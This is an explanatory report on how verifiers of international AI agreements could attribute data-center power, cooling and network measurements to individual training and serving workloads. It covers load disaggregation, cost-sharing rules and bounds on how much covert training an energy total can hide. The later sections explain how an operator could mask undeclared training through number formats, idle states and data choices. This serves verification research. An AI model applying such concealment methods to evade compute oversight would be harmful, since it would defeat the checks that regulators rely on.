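# Attributing power, cooling and network signals to individual workloads in data centers that mix AI training and serving

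## What runs side by side in a data center, and what can be measured from outside?

A data center is a building, or a group of neighboring buildings, that houses computers and the power supply, cooling and network they need. In an AI data center, most of the computers contain accelerators, chips such as Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs) that do the arithmetic of neural networks in parallel. Companies use these chips to train models and to serve them. Training adjusts a model's internal numbers using large amounts of data, and serving runs the finished model to answer users' requests. One site often does both at once, for several customers, behind a single electricity connection. Attribution means determining which of these workloads caused which part of a shared measurement.

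The task matters for proposed international agreements on AI, which might, for example, cap the amount of computation in any one training run. Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) argued in *Verification methods for international AI agreements* that states may be much more willing to accept rules if they can detect violations, and listed energy monitoring among ten detection methods. Under such an agreement, the operator runs the site and controls its jobs, schedules and equipment. The verifier is an outside party that checks whether the site complies, and it does not trust the operator's word. Declared workloads are those the operator has told the verifier about, and a covert training job is undeclared model training that runs alongside declared or permitted work.

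Physical meters appeal to verifiers who distrust the operator's hardware. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) point out in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* that relying on the chips' activity logs requires trusting that hardware, whereas a verifier could clamp its own power meter to an input cable and guard it against tampering.

### From the grid connection to the chip

Microsoft's Fairwater site near Atlanta shows what such a meter would measure. The research group Epoch AI estimates the site's IT power, which is what the computers alone can draw, at 636 megawatts (MW). According to the trade outlet TechInformed, the network of Fairwater sites supports work for OpenAI, Microsoft's AI Superintelligence Team and Microsoft's Copilot assistants.

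Electricity reaches the Atlanta site over a 230-kilovolt transmission line, according to the supercomputing specialist Lockwood. In a typical data center, transformers then lower the voltage and switchgear splits the supply into separate feeds. If the grid fails, an uninterruptible power supply, made up of batteries and electronics, provides power until the backup generators start. Power distribution units deliver the electricity to the racks, the cabinets that hold the servers. Microsoft's *Infinite scale* (2025) says that the GPUs in Atlanta have no uninterruptible supply or on-site generators because the grid there is reliable enough, but that the company has developed on-site energy storage to mask the power swings of large jobs. Each Atlanta rack holds up to 72 GPUs and draws about 140 kilowatts (kW), and a row of racks draws about 1,360 kW.

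A meter at the grid connection combines the power used by every job on every chip, the chillers and pumps, and the lighting with transformer losses and the charging or discharging of any energy storage on site. A meter on the feed to one row covers about ten racks and leaves out the central cooling plant. A rack meter covers 72 GPUs with their host processors and switches, and a chip meter covers whatever programs that chip is running. The table shows how quickly one rack's share of the reading shrinks as the meter moves outward. It combines Microsoft's rack figures with Epoch AI's estimates for the site and for typical overhead, and assumes for simplicity that racks of this kind use all the IT power.

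| Position of the meter | Capacity behind it | One rack's share |
|---|---|---|
| Rack | 140 kW | 100% |
| Row | 1,360 kW | 10% |
| All IT equipment | 636 MW | 0.022% |
| Grid connection | 763–954 MW | 0.015–0.018% |

The last line is a range because Epoch AI estimates that total facility power is 20 to 50% higher than IT power. At Atlanta, that overhead would be 127 to 318 MW, equal to the draw of 900 to 2,300 racks. Actual consumption typically averages 60 to 80% of capacity because machines are sometimes idle or under maintenance.

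A utility's meter may not measure all of the power a data center uses. Colossus 2, a data center in Memphis owned by Elon Musk's SpaceXAI, gets power from a plant across the state border in Southaven, Mississippi. The data firm Cleanview describes this plant as "behind the meter", with its own medium-voltage lines to the data center buildings. A verifier would need a meter on every power line entering the site, because measuring only the grid connection would undercount the site's power use.

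Nearly all the electricity that goes into a chip comes out as heat. At Atlanta, a liquid picks up the heat at cold plates on the GPUs and carries it around a closed, facility-wide loop to a chiller plant. Flow and temperature sensors on one rack's branch of the loop would measure that rack's heat, and similar sensors at the chiller plant would measure the total heat from everything on the loop. That total would exclude air-cooled machines. At the sister site in Wisconsin, these make up about a tenth of capacity and include older and general-purpose servers, according to Data Center Frontier's *Inside Microsoft’s Global AI Infrastructure*.

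In Microsoft's Fairwater data center in Atlanta, GPUs within a rack exchange data over NVLink, Nvidia's short-range connection. Traffic between racks crosses an Ethernet network with two tiers of switches. The racks connect to the lower tier, and the upper tier, called the spine, connects the lower switches to one another. A wide-area network links the site to Microsoft's other data centers. A tap on the lines leaving the site would collect users' requests and the replies, dataset transfers, and the traffic of any job that spans several sites. Data Center Frontier's *Microsoft’s Fairwater Atlanta and the Rise of the Distributed AI Supercomputer* describes the most frequent exchanges in training as staying within a rack or a single site, so this tap would miss them. A tap at the spine would collect traffic between groups of racks, with all jobs mixed together, but nothing that travels over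 NVLink. One advantage of network traffic over current and heat is that packets carry source and destination addresses.

### One operator or many tenants

Fairwater is a hyperscale site, where one very large cloud company owns the chips, assigns the jobs and can record which job ran where. In a colocation data center, a landlord leases space, power and cooling to many tenants, who often bring their own equipment and have their own secrets to protect. *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles for Whole-Facility Data Center Infrastructure* (Vercellino, Willard and colleagues, 2026) describes how little outsiders learn from either kind of site. Hyperscale companies rarely disclose their loads, which they treat as business-sensitive, and colocation sites often have limited visibility into power use by individual racks or servers.

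A verifier faces different obstacles at hyperscale and colocation sites. A hyperscale operator could account for every job but might lie about one. A colocation landlord might answer honestly but not know what the tenants' machines are doing, and one tenant's consent to monitoring does not bind the others on the same feed. But where a colocation tenant has its own racks, a meter on those racks measures only that tenant. At a hyperscale site, scheduling software can place different customers' jobs on the same racks from one day to the next, so a verifier can infer little about who is using a rack from its position.

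Colossus 2 falls between the two types. SpaceXAI owns the chips, and Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* lists the site's users as Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, Cursor, which makes a programming tool, and SpaceXAI itself. That profile put the site at 946 MW of IT power in August 2026. Epoch AI's overview of the sector now lists it at 1,246 MW, the largest of the 99 sites covered. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, quotes the prospectus for SpaceX's share offering. According to the prospectus, in May 2026 the company was training its Grok 5 model at Colossus 2, and Anthropic had agreed to pay $1.25 billion a month for capacity there and at the older Colossus site.

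### The workloads, and how far they mix

A large synchronous training run spreads one model over thousands of chips. About once a second, the chips compute together and then exchange results, so their power draw rises and falls in step. Fine-tuning trains an existing model further on a smaller, more specific dataset, and its power draw follows the same cycle more slowly.

Serving a language model has two phases. During prefill, the model reads the whole prompt at once in a short burst of intense computation. During decode, it generates the answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, at lower power. *From Servers to Sites* (2026) shows both phases in power measurements of an H100, an Nvidia data-center GPU, that served a small language model at an average of one request every four seconds. Power rose sharply when new requests arrived, stayed level during decoding, and dropped when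 a request finished. A large service's power draw combines very many such traces, which have no common rhythm because users send requests at different times.

Batch inference runs a model over a queue of documents or other data with no user waiting for the result, so the operator can run it whenever chips are free. It can also be part of training. *Valve* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) notes that training now uses inference to select data, produce trial answers and score them. A chip that is generating tokens may therefore be working for a training run.

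Other machines do no AI work and instead store files, host websites or run a tenant's databases. Still others are idle, but their power draw can vary. *The Energy Cost of Execution-Idle in GPU Clusters* (Lei, Fernandez and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes deep idle, in which a GPU has no program loaded, from execution-idle, in which a program is loaded but shows almost no activity. One L40S, a mid-range data-center GPU, drew about 35 watts in deep idle and about 110 in execution-idle. If a verifier subtracted a fixed idle figure from a site's total power, the remainder would therefore depend on how many loaded programs were inactive.

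The same study is good evidence that these workloads share clusters. Lei and colleagues followed 756 GPUs at a university for 31 days in early 2026, while users ran training, batch inference and live serving side by side. They matched per-second power readings with the scheduling software's records and could attribute 93% of the GPUs' energy to users' jobs; the rest went to unallocated or deep-idle periods. This shows how easy attribution is from the inside, but it depended on the cluster's own job records, which a verifier cannot take on trust. The scale was also small. The GPUs used 74,491 kilowatt-hours in the month, an average of about 100 kW, which is less than one full rack at Atlanta draws. Lei and colleagues also caution that academic clusters run a broader mix of work than many commercial ones.

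Commercial operators have their own reason to mix workloads, because a service that must answer quickly even during bursts of demand needs spare chips that sit idle the rest of the time. The *Valve* system, built by researchers at Peking University and the Chinese technology company Tencent, uses that idle time to run batch inference on the same GPUs. It pauses the batch work within a millisecond when a user's request arrives, and resumes it only after the live service has been quiet for a while. Liu and colleagues report that this raised utilization by 34.6% on 8,054 production GPUs and saved the equivalent of 2,170 GPUs. Because mixing can save this much, a verifier cannot treat it as a sign of concealment. With Valve, a meter on a single chip may also read the sum of two workloads. Both were inference in this case, so the deployment is not evidence that operators interleave training with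 serving on one chip.

Researchers still use older records of mixed clusters. The best known comes from the Chinese company Alibaba and covers 6,500 GPUs on 1,800 machines that ran training and inference together in 2020. *Harvest* (Gopal and Kaffes, 2026) describes it as a workload mix of its time, and it predates the mass use of chatbots. A later trace from the Shanghai AI Laboratory lists 880,000 jobs from March to August 2023. Both are now out of date as descriptions of what runs in a data center. They also lack detailed power data, as Vercellino and colleagues observe, so they cannot show what a meter would have read while those jobs ran.

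### One sum and three questions

What a meter at the site boundary reads at time *t* is a sum:

P(t) = P₁(t) + P₂(t) + … + Pₙ(t) + P₀(t)

Here P is the power of the whole site, P₁ to Pₙ are the powers of its *n* workloads, and P₀ is the overhead from cooling, conversion losses and everything else that belongs to no job. The verifier knows P but can't be sure even of *n*, since a covert training job would add a workload that the operator has not mentioned.

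Kimpson and colleagues use a version of this equation to simulate a data center. In their model, one dominant workload accounts for 90% of the jobs' combined peak power, eight small training and fine-tuning jobs share the remaining 10%, and the overhead stays constant. Real overhead varies, because chillers use more power on hot days and when the chips are busy. Sites with several large customers may also have no dominant workload.

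A verifier can ask three questions about such a reading, and discussions of monitoring often conflate them. The first is how much computation took place. Energy is most directly related to this question because every operation uses some, and Wasil and colleagues propose converting a site's total energy use into an approximate count of operations. The conversion is imprecise. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute* (2026) notes, for instance, that an operator can leave a device in a high-power idle state and that a meter does not show which idle state the device is in.

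The shape of the power curve is a better indicator of what kind of computation took place than its height. A site can use exactly as much energy as its operator declared for serving, but use part of it for training. An unexpectedly large total may come from a week of heavy chatbot use.

The remaining question is whose computation it was. Suppose a verifier found the rhythm of a training run in the power supply to Colossus 2. SpaceXAI has said that it trains Grok 5 there, so the rhythm alone would not reveal a breach. The verifier would need to know whether it came from that run, from a second run the company had not declared, or from chips that a customer rents. Power readings don't identify whose computation it was, so the verifier would need a meter closer to the machines, network addresses, or the operator's declarations and some way to check them.

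Any method that answers one of these questions will sometimes miss covert training or raise an alarm when there is none. Its detection rate is the share of cases with covert training in which it raises an alarm, and its false-alarm rate is the share of cases with only declared work in which it does so. Making a method more sensitive raises both rates, so a detection rate means little without the false-alarm rate. The length of a case also matters, because shorter cases mean more judgments and more chances for a false alarm. A detector that judges five-minute stretches of power data makes 288 judgments a day. With a false-alarm rate of 1%, it would raise about three false alarms a day at a site with only declared work, or about 285 a day across the 99 sites on Epoch AI's list if all of them ran only declared work.

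## Can one power reading be divided among the workloads behind it?

Engineers first divided single power readings among appliances in homes. In the early 1980s George Hart, then at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), wanted to measure how much electricity each appliance in a house used without putting a sensor on each one. Hart (1984) described this work in *Nonintrusive Appliance Load Data Acquisition Method*, a report to its sponsor, the Electric Power Research Institute. The technique, now called non-intrusive load monitoring or disaggregation, estimates each load's power over time from one meter that measures their total.

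### From step changes to learned patterns

The original method relies on sudden changes in total power. Hart's *Nonintrusive Appliance Load Monitoring* gives the example of a refrigerator that draws 250 watts. A 250-watt jump in the total means it has switched on, and a 250-watt drop means it has switched off. Software finds each jump and drop, matches its size to an appliance, and multiplies the appliance's power by the time it was on to calculate its energy use. In a two-hour recording from one house, a refrigerator cycled three times and a heater six times, and they were easy to separate because their power changes differed in size.

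The method can handle toasters, which are either on or off, and washing machines, which step between a few fixed levels. It has trouble with light dimmers and other continuously variable devices, because they produce no steps to match.

AI workloads cover a similar range. The review *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (2026) describes training as a fairly constant load from hour to hour, with pauses when power falls within seconds toward an idle level of 20 to 25% and then recovers. Serving follows users' activity through the day and week, so a chat service's power draw varies more continuously, as a dimmer's does.

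*Grid-Oriented Probabilistic Load Forecasting for AI Data Centers* (2026) analyzed 2021 records from TX-Gaia, an MIT cluster with 448 older V100 GPUs running many separate jobs. Changes in the number of GPUs assigned to jobs explained only 31% of the variance in five-minute power changes. The rest came from jobs that were already running, so a method that treated every step in total power as a job starting or stopping would misread most of the variation.

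Later methods learn how each load behaves over time. *A Comprehensive Review on the NILM Algorithms for Energy Disaggregation* (Verma, Anwar and colleagues, 2021) models the meter reading as the sum of the appliances' power plus an error term. In a hidden Markov model, each appliance has a set of states and probabilities of moving between them, and the algorithm finds the sequence of states that best explains the readings. Neural networks train on recordings of both the whole house's power and its appliances' power. One type, the denoising autoencoder, recovers a chosen appliance's power from the whole-house reading by removing everything else as noise.

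In *Residential Energy Monitoring and Computerized Surveillance via Utility Power Flows*, Hart warned that others could use the technique for surveillance. A verifier would use it for much the same purpose, but a data center operator might rearrange workloads to disguise them in the power reading, which households don't usually do with their appliances.

### Why one total can have several explanations

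A load is easiest to separate if it is large, has a few distinct power levels and repeats a regular cycle. Each additional on/off device makes separation harder because it doubles the number of possible combinations. *Proficiency of Power Values for Load Disaggregation* (Pöchacker, Egarter and Elmenreich, 2015) counts the combinations for ten devices that draw 5, 10, 15 and so on up to 50 watts. Their 1,024 on/off combinations produce only 56 different totals, and up to 40 combinations share the same total, so a single reading of that total could not show which devices were on, even with a perfect meter.

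If each device drew exactly twice as much power as the one before, every combination of devices would add up to a different total. With ten devices, the largest would draw 512 times as much as the smallest. With thirty, the ratio would be over 500 million, so no real site could arrange its workloads this way.

Patterns over time can settle many of these cases, but not all. *Fundamental Limits of Nonintrusive Load Monitoring* (Dong, Ohlsson and colleagues, 2013) derives upper bounds on the chance that any algorithm can distinguish between two scenarios. The bounds depend on the noise in the measurement, how often the meter takes a reading and how people use the devices.

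In an invented example, three workloads in a data center share one meter, which reads 900 kW at noon. The batch inference job and the fine-tuning job each run at full power or not at all, while the chat service can draw anything from 200 to 600 kW.

| Workload | Possible power | Split A | Split B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Batch inference | 0 or 300 kW | 300 kW | 0 kW |
| Fine-tuning | 0 or 500 kW | 0 kW | 500 kW |
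| Chat service | 200–600 kW | 600 kW | 400 kW |
| **Meter reading** | | **900 kW** | **900 kW** |

Both splits fit the reading perfectly, and no others do. In split A the site is only serving models, and in split B more than half of its power goes to training. Any one of the following facts would decide between them:

- **A known schedule.** If the fine-tuning job runs only at night, split A is correct. But a verifier would usually get the schedule from the operator.
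- **A second meter.** If a meter on the chat service reads 400 kW, the other two workloads must be using 500 kW, so split B is correct.
- **A known signature.** Suppose the fine-tuning job pauses every ten minutes, cutting its power by 400 kW for a few seconds. If these dips appear in the total, the job is running.

How much a second meter helps depends on where it is placed. *Quantification of Disaggregation Difficulty with Respect to the Number of Meters* (Azizi, Beheshti and Bolouki, 2021) considers three appliances. One has two power levels, each similar to a level of one of the other two. The paper scores difficulty by the average uncertainty about which appliance caused a step in power. Adding a separate meter for the confusable appliance halves the score from 0.24 to 0.12, while putting the second meter on one of the other appliances lowers it only to 0.17. Metering all three separately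 brings no improvement over 0.12.

Signatures can change. *When AI Data Center Dynamics Shift* (2026) shows that the frequencies in the current of a real AI training load shifted over two months. A verifier who recorded a job's signature in January might not recognize the same customer's training in March.

### WattScope's tests on data-center servers

In *WattScope* (2023), the main study of disaggregation in data centers, Guan, Bashir and colleagues wanted to estimate each application's power from a server's external meter, using one average reading every five minutes. They knew of no public dataset that recorded each application's true power, which they needed to check the estimates.

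The researchers simulated the power use of shared servers from Microsoft Azure's records of processor and memory use for about 2.7 million virtual machines, which are software-defined computers that can share one physical server, and similar records from Google. They replayed samples of this activity on a metered server to learn how usage translates into watts, then added up the resulting power curves. They acknowledge that their simulated results measure only the error in dividing the total, not the error in converting usage to power.

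WattScope's neural network estimates one application's current power from the last 100 readings of the server's total, which cover a little over eight hours. The cluster's scheduling software supplies the number of applications on the server and how large, variable and regular their power use generally is. WattScope uses this information to choose a model trained on a similar mix. In the tests, Guan and colleagues assumed that the information was correct, and most of the models had trained on data from the same application they were estimating.

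Guan and colleagues measured error as the average gap between estimated and true power, divided by the application's mean power. With five applications on one simulated server, the error averaged 22.4%, a moderate improvement over the 32.5% from the very crude method of always guessing each application's mean power. On 1,100 simulated servers based on Google's records, with about 40 applications each, the average error was 9.2%. It exceeded 20% on 86 servers and reached 90% on the worst. They also replayed the workloads of 30 servers on physical machines for three weeks and measured an average error of 7.1%.

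Much of this accuracy comes from how steady ordinary cloud applications are. In a sample of 10,000 Azure jobs, 91% had a detectable cycle, and about 85% averaged less than 30 watts out of a possible 200. Errors tended to be larger for applications whose power varied more.

In WattScope's tests, the error fell as the number of background applications rose. This seems to contradict the experience with houses, where more appliances make disaggregation less accurate. Guan and colleagues explain that the fluctuations of many applications partly cancel, which leaves a smoother background. They also trained their network to pick out a single known application, with a different model for each number of background applications.

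This trend is unlikely to continue up to the scale of a site. If background jobs fluctuate independently, a hundred times as many of them will produce fluctuations ten times as large in watts, though smaller as a fraction of the total. One job of fixed size would therefore be harder to detect. Guan and colleagues also describe using WattScope to divide a rack's reading among its servers, but their results are all for individual servers. Five-minute averages also remove the roughly once-a-second rhythm of a synchronous training run.

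### From ordinary processors to GPUs

WattScope's method of reconstructing power would be less reliable on AI chips. *Beyond Scalar Flexibility* (2026), which estimates GPU power from utilization records, notes that its basic curve for training can exceed measured average power by 15 to 45%. Decoding poses the opposite problem because it draws substantial power even when the chip reports low utilization.

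Vamja, Ray and colleagues (2025), in *On the Partitioning of GPU Power among Multi-Instances*, tried to divide the power of a single GPU. Nvidia's A100 can be split into as many as seven isolated partitions for different customers. It reports utilization for each partition but power only for the whole chip. The researchers found no single model that worked across diverse workloads. When they ran 32-bit and 64-bit arithmetic on a GPU at the same time, the chip drew much less power than their models of each kind alone would predict. The power a job draws when running alone therefore doesn't reliably predict how much it adds on a shared chip.

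Power measurements of one job on a shared machine can also be very inaccurate simply because they include other users' jobs. *Minibatch persistency, eight years later* (2026) reports an attempt to measure one job with the power sensor of a server whose other GPUs were running other users' jobs. The sensor overstated the job's energy about elevenfold. Subtracting the server's idle power did not help, because the remainder still included the power used by the other jobs.

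Researchers get much better results when they have the operator's logs. *Enabling users to work sustainably on shared institute computing resources* (2026) trained a neural network on readings from rack power units and minute-by-minute records of processor and GPU use. The network's estimates, added up over all the test data, came within 2% of the measured total. Overestimates and underestimates can cancel in that total, so the error for a given machine at a given minute could be larger. *Untangling GPU Power Consumption* develops job-level estimates for rented cloud GPUs, where monitoring may be limited or absent.

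Even with access inside the server, attribution software does not completely remove the influence of neighboring workloads. *Nf-PEAK* (2026) attributes energy to scientific workflows on shared servers. When unrelated work ran alongside one workflow, the processors' energy reading rose by 50.7%. The energy attributed to the workflow should have stayed almost the same, but it rose by 18.6%, while the running time rose by only 5.8%.

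All of these methods also need trustworthy measurements to learn from. *The Energy Blind Spot* (2026) makes this point about a small Nvidia computer that lacks the necessary power counters. A verifier would face a harder problem, because the operator controls the machines on which these measurements would be taken.

### Estimating a load and sharing a bill

Much of the research on dividing data-center power aims to charge customers or report their carbon emissions, rather than to estimate each workload's load. An estimate is a factual claim that a meter on the load could check. Allocating a cost means deciding who should pay for shared power, such as lighting or the idle power of a shared server. Guan and colleagues call the treatment of a server's idle power largely a subjective policy choice.

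The simplest rule is to divide power proportionally. *Coca4ai* (2024), a monitoring system for a research cluster with 32 GPUs, divides power among jobs on the same machine in proportion to the processor time each one uses. *Carbon accounting in the Cloud* (2024) describes Google Cloud's method, which assigns the idle power of a dedicated machine to its owner. It divides the idle power of shared machines in proportion to the resources allocated to each user, weighted by how much power those resources need.

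The Shapley value, from game theory, is the standard alternative. It treats the workloads as arriving one at a time, assigns each the power it adds on arrival, and averages these amounts over every possible order of arrival. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Shapley Energy Attribution to Large LLM Batches*, list four conditions that only this rule satisfies together: the shares add up to the total, interchangeable workloads get equal shares, a workload that never adds energy gets a share of zero, and the shares of separate totals can be added together.

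Suppose workloads X, Y and Z draw 600, 300 and 100 kW in a hall with three shared costs:

- **Fixed overhead** is 120 kW whenever the hall is open. The first workload to arrive adds all of it and the others add nothing. Each is first in a third of the possible orders, so each pays 40 kW. *FaasMeter* (2024), which measures the energy of short cloud programs, also uses Shapley principles and divides idle power evenly.
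- **Cooling** uses 0.1 kW for every kilowatt of heat, 100 kW in all. Each workload pays for its own heat, which comes to 60, 30 and 10 kW.
- **Resistive losses** in the wiring grow with the square of the load and come to 50 kW. If the losses are k(x + y + z)², the Shapley share of X is kx(x + y + z), because every pair of workloads splits its joint term equally. The shares are therefore proportional to power: 30, 15 and 5 kW.

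| Workload | Own power | Proportional bill | Shapley bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 600 kW | 762 kW | 730 kW |
| Y | 300 kW | 381 kW | 385 kW |
| Z | 100 kW | 127 kW | 155 kW |
| **Total** | **1,000 kW** | **1,270 kW** | **1,270 kW** |

The choice of rule can matter far more than it does here. Luo and colleagues studied requests that a language model processes together in batches. At every step, the GPU reads the model's weights from memory once for the whole batch, and this shared work accounted for 83.7% of the energy in one batch of eight requests. A token-based split assigned 356 joules to a request with a long prompt and a short answer, though its Shapley share was only 127. Calculating the exact shares took 255 runs, one for every possible group of requests, and 32 requests would need about 4.3 billion. Luo and colleagues avoid these runs by calculating the shares from the scheduling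 software's log of which requests took part in each step.

A request's fair share can depend on which other requests run with it, so a bill based on that share can be fair and still be a poor measure of the customer's computation. When Luo and colleagues moved the same 32 requests from a batch of 32 to a batch of 256, their shares fell to between 29 and 86% of what they had been.

Dividing the total can't reveal an undeclared job either. Suppose a covert training job drawing 100 kW joins X, Y and Z. With the extra cooling and losses, the hall now uses about 1,390 kW. If the operator divides this proportionally among the three declared workloads, each bill rises by 9.5% and the bills still add up to the meter reading. They would add up whatever the covert job did, because the rule divides the whole total among the declared workloads. Shapley bills calculated for the same three customers must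 also add up to the total. A customer would need an independent estimate of what the bill should have been to notice anything wrong.

### When one load is missing from the list

Disaggregation methods similarly assume a known list of loads, or at least a count and a description of them, and look for the combination that best fits the total. If a load is missing from the list, its power ends up in the estimates for the others or in the error term.

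In the noon example, suppose the site is running the batch job at 300 kW, the chat service at 400 kW and a covert training job at 200 kW. The fine-tuning job is off, and the verifier has an accurate schedule showing this. Only split A then fits the total, so the verifier concludes that the chat service is drawing 600 kW, which is too high by the full 200 kW of the covert job. Without the schedule, a meter on the chat service would not reveal the error, because the remaining 500 kW is exactly what the fine-tuning job would use. With both the schedule and the meter, the verifier can account for only 700 of the 900 kW and knows that something is missing.

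Methods that force the estimates to match the total discard this evidence. Vamja and colleagues scale their estimates for each partition to add up to the GPU's measured power. That is sensible when the list of users is complete, but it would spread an unlisted program's power over the listed ones. WattScope instead tracks the gap between the meter reading and the sum of its estimates. If the gap stays large, it switches to another model, on the assumption that the number or character of the applications has changed. A verifier would want to investigate the gap, though a small one would be weak reassurance at a site where a few hundred kilowatts could be wrongly attributed to chat services.

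Electricity companies search for unmetered loads by comparing meters at different levels of the grid. The power entering a branch should equal the sum of the readings further down plus losses, so a persistent difference suggests an unmetered load. *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (Parshall, 2026) describes how the Canadian utility BC Hydro used this method against cannabis growers who were stealing about 850 gigawatt-hours a year. The utility compared readings from about 9,000 devices and eventually reduced the theft by more than 80%.

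Parshall applied the same idea to a hidden group of 16 H100 GPUs, which would draw about 26 kW with cooling. At a substation meter carrying about 1 MW, ordinary daytime loads produced steps of 30 to 53 kW, larger than the step the GPUs would make when they switched on. Subtracting downstream readings on the Caltech campus left only 3.6 to 5.3 kW of noise, so a 26 kW step would stand out clearly.

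The comparison reveals a hidden load only if that load bypasses the downstream meters. A covert training job on declared racks would draw power through the same meters as the declared work, so the readings would still match. Parshall similarly concludes that GPUs hidden behind a larger business's meter can't be detected directly from the grid, and therefore estimates how many sites inspectors would have to visit in person.

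## How much computation can an energy total conceal?

Comparing meters cannot expose a covert training job on declared racks, but the job still uses energy. A verifier who knew how much energy the declared work should have used could notice that the total was too high. This test doesn't require dividing the total among workloads, only a reliable rate for converting energy into computation.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) outlines such a scheme. The verifier multiplies the chips' measured power by the number of operations they perform per unit of energy, and adds up the result over time. But the number of operations per unit of energy depends on what the chips are doing. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham used measurements of Nvidia's A100, a chip from 2020, to calculate how much work this uncertainty could hide. They found that a verifier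 with only a power meter and a check on the number format of the declared work could not rule out hidden work equal to 116% of what the chip could do in that format.

### Why one total fits many amounts of work

The power of a single chip is

P = r·F + P₀

Here F is the number of operations (multiplications or additions) the chip performs per second, r is the energy each one takes, and P₀ is overhead, the power the chip draws whether or not it is calculating. Suppose a chip spends 200 joules on calculation. It has performed 200 trillion operations if each takes 1 picojoule (pJ, a trillionth of a joule) but only 100 trillion if each takes 2 pJ, and the meter reading is the same in both cases.

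The value of r depends on the chip's circuits, which use energy mainly when bits change. If a fraction α of the circuits switch in a clock cycle, the chip uses energy αCV² in that cycle, where C is the capacitance of the circuits and V is the supply voltage. If it completes N operations per cycle, r = αCV²/N. The formula doesn't include clock speed, although a faster clock usually needs a higher voltage. A power meter doesn't measure any of these terms, and the operator can influence all of them.

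Number format had the biggest influence on energy per operation in the A100 tests. Chips can store numbers in 32 bits down to 8 or even 4, and shorter formats need less circuitry per operation. Kimpson and colleagues found that a 32-bit floating-point operation took 13.5 times as much energy as an 8-bit integer (INT8) operation.

Energy use also depends on the values being multiplied, because multiplying the same values repeatedly flips few bits. In the A100 tests, this changed the energy per operation by a factor of 1.88. *Understanding the Impact of Input Entropy on FPU, CPU, and GPU Power* (Bhalachandra, Austin and colleagues, 2022) had already reported a similar effect on the same type of chip. Multiplying two large matrices drew about 239 watts when all the entries in each matrix were identical and 398 watts when they were random. The random case also ran 4% slower, so each operation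 took about 74% more energy.

Fetching data from memory can take far more energy than calculating with it. *From Tokens to Watt-hours* (2026) uses figures of 0.52 pJ per operation and 11.68 pJ per bit read from memory for the H100, the A100's successor. Reading one 16-bit model weight therefore takes 187 pJ. During decoding, a chip uses each weight for about two operations per request, so a request processed alone takes about 94 pJ per operation. If 64 requests share each reading of the weights, this falls to about 2 pJ. Kimpson and colleagues tested only large matrix multiplications, which reuse each number many times, and found that the location of the data changed the energy used by just 4%. They expect a much larger effect for work limited by memory. Their range of energy per operation is probably too narrow for a site that serves language models.

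Energy per operation scales with the square of the supply voltage, so it is about 1.5 times as high at 10% above the normal voltage as at 10% below. Kimpson and colleagues took this figure from the general physics of chips because the cluster they used did not let them control the clock.

Engineers can still predict the energy use of a job they know. Enskat and Wiesner (2026), in *Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power*, did almost 3,000 training runs on six types of GPU and fitted a straight line relating power to the share of the chip's peak arithmetic rate that the job achieved. The predictions were off by about 10% with one line per type of chip, and by about 1% with a separate line for each number format and batch size. Karfakis, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *TokenJoule*, predicted the energy use of known training and serving jobs on A100s with average errors of 3 to 7%.

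Inferring computation from energy use is much harder than predicting energy use from computation. Among the A100 runs that Karfakis and colleagues measured, some took nearly the same time, but their energy use differed by a factor of up to 6.6. When Enskat and Wiesner trained on one example at a time, the chips achieved less than 1.3% of their peak arithmetic rate but still drew about 60% as much power as they did with 128 at a time. An operator who wants to mislead a verifier can choose among all the workloads consistent with the energy reading.

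### From spare energy to hidden operations

Kimpson and colleagues assume that the verifier has a perfect, tamper-proof power meter. They also assume that the verifier knows how many operations the operator declared and that this work really ran, which the meter cannot confirm. In their model, the operator controls everything else.

Suppose the operator declares D operations over some period. Each uses between r₁ and r₂ of energy, but the verifier does not know the exact figure. The operator also performs H hidden operations, each using at least q. The overhead energy lies in a range of width W.

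An honest operator could have used as much as r₂ for each declared operation, plus the highest possible overhead. The verifier can't object to any total up to that amount. The operator has the most energy to spare if the declared work actually cost r₁ per operation and the overhead was at its lowest. Hidden work can then use the difference:

q·H ≤ (r₂ − r₁)·D + W

Let M be the most operations the chip could have performed in the period in the declared format. The declared utilization, h = D/M, is the fraction of this capacity that the declared work used. Dividing both sides by q·M gives the energy limit on hidden work as a fraction of the chip's capacity:

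H/M ≤ s·h + b, where s = (r₂ − r₁)/q and b = W/(q·M)

The slope s is the ratio of the uncertainty about a declared operation's energy to the energy a hidden operation uses. The constant b is the amount of hidden work that the uncertainty about overhead could conceal even if the operator declared nothing.

Hidden work also needs time on the chip. Declared work takes up at least a fraction h of the period, even at the chip's peak rate, and leaves at most 1 − h free. The hidden work may use a faster number format than the declared work. If γ is the ratio of the two formats' peak rates, the free time has room for (1 − h)·γ of hidden work. Both limits apply, so the hidden-compute bound is the smaller of the two:

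β(h) = min[s·h + b, (1 − h)·γ]

The two limits pull in opposite directions. More declared work means more energy that the verifier can't account for precisely, and so more cover for hidden work. But it also leaves less of the machine free. A fully occupied chip has plenty of cover and no room, while an idle one has plenty of room and little cover. The worst case for the verifier is where the two limits are equal:

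h\* = (γ − b)/(s + γ) and β\* = γ·(s + b)/(s + γ)

β measures hidden work against the chip's capacity in the declared format, so it can exceed 1 when the hidden work uses a faster format. These formulas hold when b is less than γ.

Measuring for longer does not reduce β. Random errors in a meter average out over time, but uncertainty about the energy per operation doesn't, and both the spare energy and the chip's capacity grow in proportion to the length of the period.

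### The A100 measurements

To find the range of energy per operation for declared work, Kimpson and colleagues ran matrix multiplications in every combination of five number formats, two memory arrangements and six kinds of data. Across the 60 combinations, one operation took between 0.786 and 19.5 pJ. They assume the verifier can confirm that the declared work ran in 16-bit floating point (FP16), which narrows the range to between 1.10 and 2.19 pJ.

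They measured the energy of the hidden work by adding it to a fixed amount of FP16 work in a ten-second window. INT8 multiplication of matrices filled with zeros used the least energy, with each extra operation adding 0.53 pJ to the window's total. They used the lower end of the statistical uncertainty, 0.51 pJ. Dividing the total energy by the number of operations would have given a higher figure, because it would have included energy that the chip uses even without the hidden work.

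The overhead figures come from 25 readings of the idle chip. The lowest was 62.9 watts, before any program had loaded, and the highest was 96.2 watts, just after heavy work. Allowing for a 5% error in the meter widened the gap between them to 41.2 watts.

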